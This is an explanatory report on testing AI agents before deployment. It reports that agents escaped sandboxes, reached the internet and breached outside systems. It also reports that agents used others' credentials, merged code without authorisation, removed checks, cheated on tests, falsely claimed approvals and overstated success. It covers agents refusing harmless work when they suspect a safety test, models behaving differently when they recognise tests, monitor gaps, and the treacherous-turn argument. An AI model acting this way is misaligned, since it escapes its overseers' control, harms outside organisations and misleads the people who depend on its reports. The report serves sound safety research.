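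In August, OpenAI made pausing the default response to the most serious type of alert. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible rule for a prototype, because an unnecessary pause wastes some research time, while continuing by mistake may harm outsiders.

An incident on September 20 showed that the August rule wasn't enough. During training, a research model used a configuration error to get past its internet restrictions and reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. But staff didn't manually stop the run until about 2.5 hours later, NDTV reports. If the alert was of the most serious type, that was about five times as long as the rule allowed.

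OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff who expect dangerous runs to stop automatically may assume a run is safe because it hasn't stopped. They need to decide for themselves whether to stop it and treat the automatic stop as a backup.

The July agents sent an average of about 560 messages and files an hour, so they would have sent about 1,400 during a 2.5-hour delay. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, even if the job does not respond.

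OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident and, during the pause, had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigurations that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with each other, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The exercise was worthwhile because it exposed these weaknesses in environments that OpenAI had been strengthening since July.

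The company fixed the flaws, barred live internet access during frontier training and resumed on October 1. According to its statement in The Tribune, the tests found no easy way for agents to get online and hide it from the company's monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would detect.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

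### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and had to respond without knowing their identity or aims. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had made the connection only on July 20, so most of the delay came from slow detection.

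In September, OpenAI said the AI field lacked standards for when and how to report such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The company has since published a reporting framework with six initial reports, according to its *Research and releases*. By late October, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, The Straits Times reports. The number of notices suggests that developers should prepare to notify affected organisations before a test begins, while they can still decide which records they will need.

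### A checklist for a prototype test

The developer should settle four matters in writing before the first run.

1. Containment: List everything the sandbox can reach, including shared services, and check the configuration on the day of the test. Have other agents try to break out first. Then assume that one barrier has failed and work out what would still stop the agent. Keep the monitors on even if refusals are off, and store the records where the agent can't change them.
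2. Outsiders at risk: Name the organisations that an escaped agent would be most likely to reach, with a security contact for each. Hugging Face was a foreseeable target because it hosted data related to the test. Suppliers of shared software and other customers of the same cloud company also belong on the list.
3. Authority to stop: Put a named person on duty for the whole run, with the power to end it without asking anyone. Rehearse the stop, including a case in which the automatic system fails. Require a second person to approve any restart, after reading the earlier alerts as well as the latest one.
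4. Duty to notify: Decide who will contact an affected organisation and how soon. The deadline should run from the first reasonable suspicion that the agent reached its systems, because a full investigation may take weeks and the organisation needs to protect itself in the meantime.

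## Measuring what a prototype would do in use

Once a prototype can run without endangering outsiders, its developer has to find out what it would do with real users at full scale. It is better to start this review from the harms the agent could cause and then choose tests, because a developer that starts from its existing tests may never look for the worst outcomes.

Measurement starts with an impact table, which lists each unwanted outcome, whom it would affect, how badly, and whether anyone could undo it. The table below covers the hypothetical coding agent described earlier, which would handle one million tasks a day. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives three of the outcomes in the table (the deleted database, the leaked key and the malicious package) as examples of failures that developers already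 know about.

| Unwanted outcome | Whom it affects, and how many | How bad it is | Can anyone undo it? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent merges a faulty change | One customer, and perhaps thousands of people who use its software | Usually lost time | Yes, once someone notices | Field trial |
| It deletes a live database | One customer and everyone with records there | Severe | Only back to the last backup | Behaviour evaluation; test of the backups |
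| It leaks an API key (a secret code that lets a program use a service) | One customer and the people whose data the key protects | Severe | The customer can replace the key but can't recall copied data | Behaviour evaluation; safeguard test |
| It installs a malicious package (ready-made code from outside) | One customer, then anyone who installs that customer's software | Severe, and it can spread | Partly | Behaviour evaluation with harmless decoys; safeguard test |
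| An attacker uses it to break into other companies | Outsiders who never chose to use the agent | Possibly very severe | Usually not | Capability evaluation; safeguard test |

Developers can draw on published safety policies for the most severe rows. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. The threats that appear most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. These policies mostly concern catastrophic harm, so a developer that copied their lists would still have to add less severe harms, such as a deleted database.

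The developer should also write down how often it could tolerate each outcome. For this agent, the company might accept 1,000 faulty merges a day, since engineers can reverse them, but only one leaked key a day and one unrecoverable database a year. At a million tasks a day, those limits are one in a thousand tasks, one in a million, and one in 365 million, a range that no single kind of test can cover.

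### Four kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation suits the attacker in the last row. Testers switch off refusals, give the model good tools and many attempts, and see whether it can carry out an attack in a sandbox. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities. One success shows that the model can carry out the attack, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have written poor instructions or stopped too soon. Neither result shows how often the agent would attack anyone in ordinary use. Developers usually compare the result with a capability threshold to help decide how strong the safeguards must be.

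In a behaviour evaluation, testers give the agent its normal instructions and count how often it misbehaves. They can write tasks that tempt it to misbehave, such as one where deleting a database is the quickest way to finish, or sample tasks that resemble ordinary use. Tempting tasks can reveal failures that a sample would probably miss, but the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Testers can estimate that rate from a sample if the failure is common enough to appear in it. With either kind of task, the agent may behave better if it recognises the test.

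OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to take such a sample. The company removes the old model's reply from recent conversations and has the new model write its own. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations and estimated how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur. The median error was a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were around tenfold. OpenAI registered its predictions in advance for only one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made the others in retrospect, which is an easier test. The method would have caught one new behaviour before release, a model using a browser tool as a calculator and presenting this as a web search.

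An agent is harder to replay because it could change live systems. For its coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools. That model could use the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool responses. A judge tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. The simulated runs fooled the judge 49.5% of the time when the model had these resources, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 11.6% of the time when it did not.

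Even a realistic replay can miss severe outcomes if they are rare. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If each of the coding agent's tasks counted as one message, a failure just below that rate could happen almost five times a day without appearing in the simulation.

In a safeguard test, the testers assume that the agent or its user has already tried to do something harmful. Because such attempts are rare, they plant enough bad requests or harmful actions to measure how many the safeguard stops. The test doesn't measure how often the agent would attempt harm on its own.

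A field trial gives the agent to a limited number of real users. It is the only source of evidence on how the agent behaves when real users write vague requests, approve changes without reading them or leave it running overnight. It is a bad way to look for severe failures, because the users who discover them also suffer the damage.

### What a clean record shows

The earlier limits for driverless cars and the coding agent used the approximation 3/*n*. The exact 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* independent runs have only a 5% chance of all being clean:

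(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time.

Doctors used this rule long before AI developers did. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients with a procedure and had not yet seen a disaster. For smaller samples, the exact formula is better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives a bound of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, where 3/*n* would give 15%.

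| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at one million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If 3,000 test runs produce no failures, the agent could still fail as often as 1,000 times a day in use. That test would be enough for the limit on faulty merges, but the limit of one leaked key a day needs about three million clean runs. The limit of one unrecoverable database a year needs about 1.1 billion, or three years of the agent's full output, so the company has to rely on backups and narrow permissions to meet it.

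The true failure rate may be far below this bound. An agent that never fails would complete all 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 74% chance of doing the same, but it would fail about 100 times a day in use. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1,600 failures a day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a reviewer's mind. It compares two possible rates of harmful answers, such as 1% and 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower one, so it is almost worthless as evidence. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent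 harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Improving a test can help more than enlarging it. In one of Kaur's illustrations, testers run an attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a 0.1% rate. Those percentages are invented, and a developer can't assume similar ones. It could estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the attack on a sandboxed version of the agent that it had deliberately made unsafe.

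Testing safeguards also reduces the number of runs needed. If testers plant 59 harmful requests and the people approving the agent's actions refuse all of them, then by the same formula they miss at most 5%. If the agent has also completed 30,000 clean runs without approval, its attempts at harmful actions are limited to one in 10,000 tasks. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in 200,000, or five failures a day. Establishing that from clean runs alone would take 600,000 tasks. The combined result has a confidence level of at least 90%, because each bound could be wrong 5% of the time. It also assumes that approvers catch real mistakes as reliably as planted ones, but real mistakes may look much more like ordinary work.

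### Runs that count for less

All of these calculations assume that each run is an independent, accurate observation, but repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. If the team runs 300 tasks ten times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the task, it has only 300 independent results, and the bound is about 1% instead of 0.1%. *Physical AI* gives a similar warning about robot trials that share equipment or an operator.

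Developers' published results can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of no or almost no failures or successes in several developers' documents. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while the tests reported for Google's Gemini allowed between five and 30, depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of runs or a rounding rule may not mean zero events. The audit selected documents that contained such results, so it doesn't show how common they are.

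Missed failures raise the bound too. If the testers or their automatic grader detect only 80% of failures, 3/*n* becomes 3.75/*n*, and 3,000 apparently clean runs could still mean up to 1,250 failures a day. The company can measure how many failures are missed by having experts read a random sample of the runs that the grader passed.

If a team keeps fixing and retesting a prototype until one version has a clean record, that version may have passed by chance. Suppose the team tests each version for 3,000 runs, but none of the fixes works and the true failure rate stays at 0.1%. Each version then has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the first 14 versions passes is 51%. The team should therefore report every set of runs, including the ones that failed.

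### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Li and colleagues calculate a bound on the chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure, one the developer hasn't had the chance to see and fix or prepare for. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't recorded. The classic estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 30 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 3,000 runs, the chance of a new kind on the next run is roughly 1%.

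Ordinary bounds on that estimate are valid only if the team decides the number of runs in advance. But a team is likely to check the results every day and stop when they look good, which makes stopping during a lucky streak more likely. Li and colleagues' bound stays valid however often the team checks. It works like a series of bets that new kinds of failure have become rare. The winnings grow with each run that reveals no new kind of failure and shrink with each run that does. The team can stop once the winnings are too large for luck to be a likely explanation.

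The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified 538 kinds of failure. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is modest assurance for so much testing. However, the sessions included failures of every severity, and a developer could choose to count only severe ones.

Li and colleagues also tested a version that uses a cheap AI grader and checks only some of its labels. This reduced the sessions that needed a reliable label to 896 but increased the total to 8,943. It would suit a developer that can run its agent cheaply but has few experts to read the results.

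### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Another approach is to extrapolate from test results. An ordinary test records only whether a model misbehaved on each query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that it would misbehave, which might be one in 10,000 for a query that the model had always handled properly. This probability varies widely between queries, and much of the risk at large scale comes from the queries where it is highest.

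Jones and colleagues give each query a score of −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is its probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then fit a straight line and extend it to queries too rare to appear in the test. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually high values, gives reason to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions.

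Suppose, for example, that the coding agent's riskiest 1 in 100 tasks have at least a 0.01% chance of a serious failure, and its riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 0.1% chance. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies ln *p* by the same number, here three-quarters. The forecast is therefore 0.56% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 tasks, 2.1% for 1 in 100,000 and 5.4% for 1 in a million. If the agent did a million tasks a day, the riskiest task each day would have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing seriously, although a test of 1,000 tasks would probably have shown no such failures.

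When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider tests on the riskiest query, 72% did, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was about 50-fold. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release too early.

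Agents don't fit the method's assumptions well. The test queries and the real ones must come from the same distribution, which excludes attackers who adapt and customers who find new uses. The line depends on only ten results, so an unusual sample can shift it a long way. The experiments also used short answers from older models, and mostly calculated probabilities directly from the model instead of running it many times. Such calculations are much harder for an agent whose result depends on hundreds of steps and on how its tools respond.

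Without that shortcut, measuring a one-in-10,000 chance would take at least 10,000 runs of the same task. Doing this for 1,000 tasks would take ten million runs, more than the three million clean runs the forecast was supposed to replace. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest to save effort.

Researchers have since worked on estimates that take less computation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws outputs in a way that makes failures more common and then corrects for the distortion. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably forecast the risk in the other 70%, but that second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*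 (2026) proposes a better way to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

All three papers estimate the probability of a model's text outputs, so a developer would have to adapt their methods to an agent's actions. For now, developers have good reason to search for a failure before release if its forecast probability is high, but a low forecast is a poor reason to remove a safeguard.

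### How the scoring rule changes the result

A test result also depends on what the testers count as success. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR calculated the result in three ways.

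| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Excluding the cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, and there were few of those to begin with. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

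METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. Anyone relying on that conclusion at a release gate should give little weight to the time horizon and check the other scores.

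The right scoring rule depends on what the developer wants to know. Successful cheating may be evidence of ability if the developer is worried that an agent could break into systems, but it is a failure if the developer wants to know whether the agent can do a customer's work. Suppose the coding agent attempts 1,000 tasks, completes 800 honestly, fails 100 and passes the other 100 by changing the tests. Its score is 80% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 89% if the developer discards those tasks. None of these scores shows that the agent cheated on one task in ten, which is the most important result for deciding its permissions. The developer should choose a scoring rule before seeing the results and report the cheating separately.

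### From test scores to effects in the world

Even a well-scored test may not predict what people can achieve with a model. Two studies from February 2026 examined whether AI models help novices with biology that could be misused, with quite different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used computer-based tasks, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their odds of a correct answer were about four times as high (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory and found no clear benefit on its main outcome.

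Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

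Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have reduced the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

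Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit, so the trial does not prove that the models gave no help. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with models, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the registered outcome because the researchers added the analysis after finding that few participants had completed the tasks.

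Several things could explain the difference from the computer-based study. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer, and the models often recommended incorrect materials for one of the core tasks. About 40% of the participants who could use the models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

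The trial also ended in August 2025, so it can't show what newer models would do, particularly with more practised users. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. A developer that wanted to rely on a laboratory result for a 2026 model would need to run another trial.

The coding agent's field trial needs a comparison group and a realistic estimate of how often engineers' own changes cause an outage. Suppose the company believes that rate is 1% and wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 2%. At the usual 5% significance level, it would have to randomly assign about 2,300 tasks to the agent and 2,300 to engineers. But if the engineers' true rate is a third as high, detecting a doubling would take about 7,000 tasks in each group. The company should therefore measure the engineers' outage rate before choosing the trial's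 size.

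## Whether a passed test predicts behaviour in use

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it can't correct for a test that consistently differs from real use. Suppose the coding agent starts to ignore its instructions only after about 500 steps, and every test run ends at 200. The failure wouldn't appear in 300 of these runs or in three million. A test can also mislead because its environment differs from the one where the agent will be used, or because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

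### Short tests and artificial surroundings

According to OpenAI, the long-running model that published its results on a public site took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. A test that stopped after 30 minutes would have recorded no escape, although someone who reviewed the run carefully might have seen the attempts. Short conversation tests can also miss failures. Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may give a bad answer by the fifth (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

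Developers keep tests short mainly because long ones take so much computing time. If one run of an agent lasts a week, 3,000 runs would occupy 100 copies of it for 30 weeks. Developers can shorten a test by starting it from a saved point late in a real run, when the agent has built up a long history.

The software around a model also affects the result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated hacking exercises when that software condensed the earlier part of the run, keeping what was relevant. A test without this feature would understate the model's ability. Instructions and software also affect what a model tends to do, as OpenAI found when it ran the July test with the ones ChatGPT usually uses.

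Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the database passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test values followed a pattern, so the agent had written code that calculated them on demand. The written requirements did not state that the database must keep the data users gave it. The test data was also more predictable than real data, and random values would have exposed the fault.

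A test can mislead in this way even if the model takes it for real use. The model may behave naturally during the test and still act differently in deployment because the test represented the wrong setting. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this evaluation-deployment mismatch. Making a test harder to recognise therefore solves only part of the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's chain of thought for mentions of being in a test. They can also ask the model directly or look for signs in its internal activity.

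In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. They trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

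The training also made the models more likely to remark that they were being tested. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they had noticed the test.

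Stated awareness can't account for most of the improvement in o3, though, because it rose by only 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6. For o4-mini, it could account for at most 4.6 points of the 8.4-point improvement. Awareness that the models never stated could account for more.

The same collaboration measured a much larger rise in stated awareness, from 2% to 20.6%, during an experimental RL run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) adds that models reasoned about what the grader would reward and searched for the program that would grade them. This is a plausible side effect of ordinary training, because RL strengthens whatever gets a high score, and working out how the grader judges answers can help get one. But this was a single run, and the 20.6% is weak evidence of the rate in any released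 model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this kind of reasoning about grading and oversight "metagaming" and argues for studying it now, while models still do much of it openly.

OpenAI found that models behaved worse when they recognised a safety test. Many people would expect the opposite, which would make models look safer in tests than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in real use. In the test, called Respecting Warnings, an agent on a long task must decide what to do when it meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. For real use, the researchers found comparable moments in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

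All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their output identified the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

The agent's recognition that it was being tested didn't explain the gap on its own. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was being evaluated, its performance didn't change significantly. Performance rose sharply when they correctly told it what the test measured, and fell sharply when they told it the wrong purpose. Results followed the same pattern when the models guessed the purpose themselves. Infobae reports that runs in which the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting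 malicious instructions planted in its material. Presumably the model then took the warning for a trick and thought it should ignore it.

With those two success rates, moving a fifth of the runs from the right guess to the wrong one would lower the score by 7.7 points, even if the agent's behaviour in real use did not change. A developer could mistake that drop for a safety regression, or the opposite shift for progress.

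The study's test cases only roughly match real ones, and six models are too few for firm conclusions. OpenAI also builds such tests to provoke failures, so some of the gap may exist because the test cases are harder. OpenAI reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production. The test can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of an agent, but its failure rate shouldn't be used in an impact table.

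Other research is consistent with the idea that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than its recognition that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates remarks that a user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its limits. It reports that one open model, Qwen3-32B, complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when it thought the test was about ability. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, also warns that an agent may take more risks if it thinks a test is about performance and may refuse harmless work if it suspects a safety test. A single overall rate of awareness can hide both effects.

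The evidence is mixed, however. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that for each of three open models, runs with signs that the model was aware of being tested were unsafe less often than other runs (24% against 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Yet awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then decided that the test required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

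All these figures count only awareness that models write down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that someone reading a model's output will miss awareness that the model acts on but does not mention. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Anthropic's model Mythos, which behaved as though it had recognised a test but left no trace of this in its chain of thought. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model believed the test was real work.

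### What developers do about the gap

Tests built from real use are harder for models to recognise. When asked whether it was in a test, a model said yes for 98.9% to 100% of standard safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when OpenAI replayed real conversations, the rate of yes answers was similar to that in production. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency shifted substantially between models, replay also predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

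Tests built from real user tasks are less realistic for agents, because another model has to simulate the agent's tools. OpenAI acknowledges that an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. It also expects realism to decline over time, because an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to keep rebuilding their tests to keep them informative.

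A replay result also depends on how well the monitor can detect the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If two models failed equally often, but a monitor caught 80% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, the second would receive half as many flags. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra, and its other alignment results also improved. But a developer comparing flags should first plant known failures in both models' runs and measure how many the monitor catches.

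OpenAI builds tests from failures in use and tries to make them as long as real runs. It says that when its long-running model improved on these tests, the model also behaved more safely in production. This is useful evidence that the tests reflected behaviour in use, though OpenAI published no figures.

OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a large amount of computing power to search for dangerous misbehaviour that neither replay nor ordinary use would reveal. An auditor changes the task, watches the model's response and adapts its next attempt. OpenAI reports that these audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Like any test designed to tempt a model, an audit can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

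Some researchers instead try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity during the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* found that this affects some kinds of awareness more than others, so the overall rate can fall while the rate of the kind relevant to safety stays the same. Changing the test itself may be simpler. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked, and that it disappeared when the researchers removed instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own thinking.

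The most direct check is to compare test records with production records, as OpenAI has begun to do routinely. The coding agent's developer could do the same during staff use. Suppose the agent respects 46% of warnings in the test and 56% in real work, roughly the smallest gap OpenAI found. The developer would need about 375 comparable cases from each setting for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. For a gap as wide as the largest OpenAI found, it would need only about 22 from each.

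Outsiders can also study real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. At one million tasks a day, that rate would mean 20,000 cases of each kind daily. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so another company's rate could be quite different. Records of real use exist only after people have used the agent, so this check can protect users in the next stage but not the current one.

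### Whether each stage can warn of the next

Even if today's tests matched today's use perfectly, an older dispute would remain over whether an agent's failures at one stage give enough warning of its failures at the next. Staged development assumes that they do, and OpenAI defends this assumption under the name "iterative deployment". It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should release in limited, monitored steps, learn from what goes wrong, and strengthen its safeguards before expanding access.

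The argument depends on three premises. Capability has to grow in steps small enough for a dangerous tendency to appear first in an agent that can't yet do irreparable harm. The developer has to notice the tendency. The developer then has to correct the cause, not only the symptom, before taking the next step.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against the second premise. He described an agent whose goals differ from its developer's and which understands that the developer would retrain it or shut it down if this became obvious. While the agent is weak, its best plan is to cooperate, but it no longer has a reason to once it is too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in a sandbox is then poor evidence of safety, because a safe agent and a patient unsafe one would both behave well there.

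A short calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that an agent is secretly unsafe at 5%, and a safe agent always passes. If an unsafe one slips up with probability *q* on each of *n* independent runs, then after *n* clean runs the chance that the agent is unsafe is:

0.05(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [0.05(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 0.95]

If *q* is one in 1,000, then 3,000 clean runs reduce the chance from 5% to about 0.3%. If *q* is zero, the chance stays at 5% however many runs there are, so testing can detect a deceptive agent only if the agent sometimes gives itself away.

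The best reply is that deception is a skill, and agents will be bad at it before they are good at it. A developer that advances in small steps should therefore catch some early, failed attempts and learn that it has a problem. Bostrom's side can answer that each correction removes the failures that people can see. The remaining agents may be more honest or just harder to catch, and people cannot tell which from a clean record.

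Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that, at some level of capability, a misaligned system would kill everyone. He concluded that people have to succeed on the "first critical try" at operating a system that powerful, without the trial and error that earlier attempts allow. His argument applies even if the agent deceives no one, provided that the move to a dangerous level changes conditions enough that previously successful methods fail. Such a change is more likely if capability jumps.

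A defender of staged development can reply that harm depends on what an agent is allowed to do as well as on how capable it is. If engineers can undo any merge within ten minutes, a bad merge is not a critical try, however capable the agent. But this reply holds only if the agent can't get around its limits, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around theirs. That is partly why some people who accept Yudkowsky's argument want to cap capability itself.

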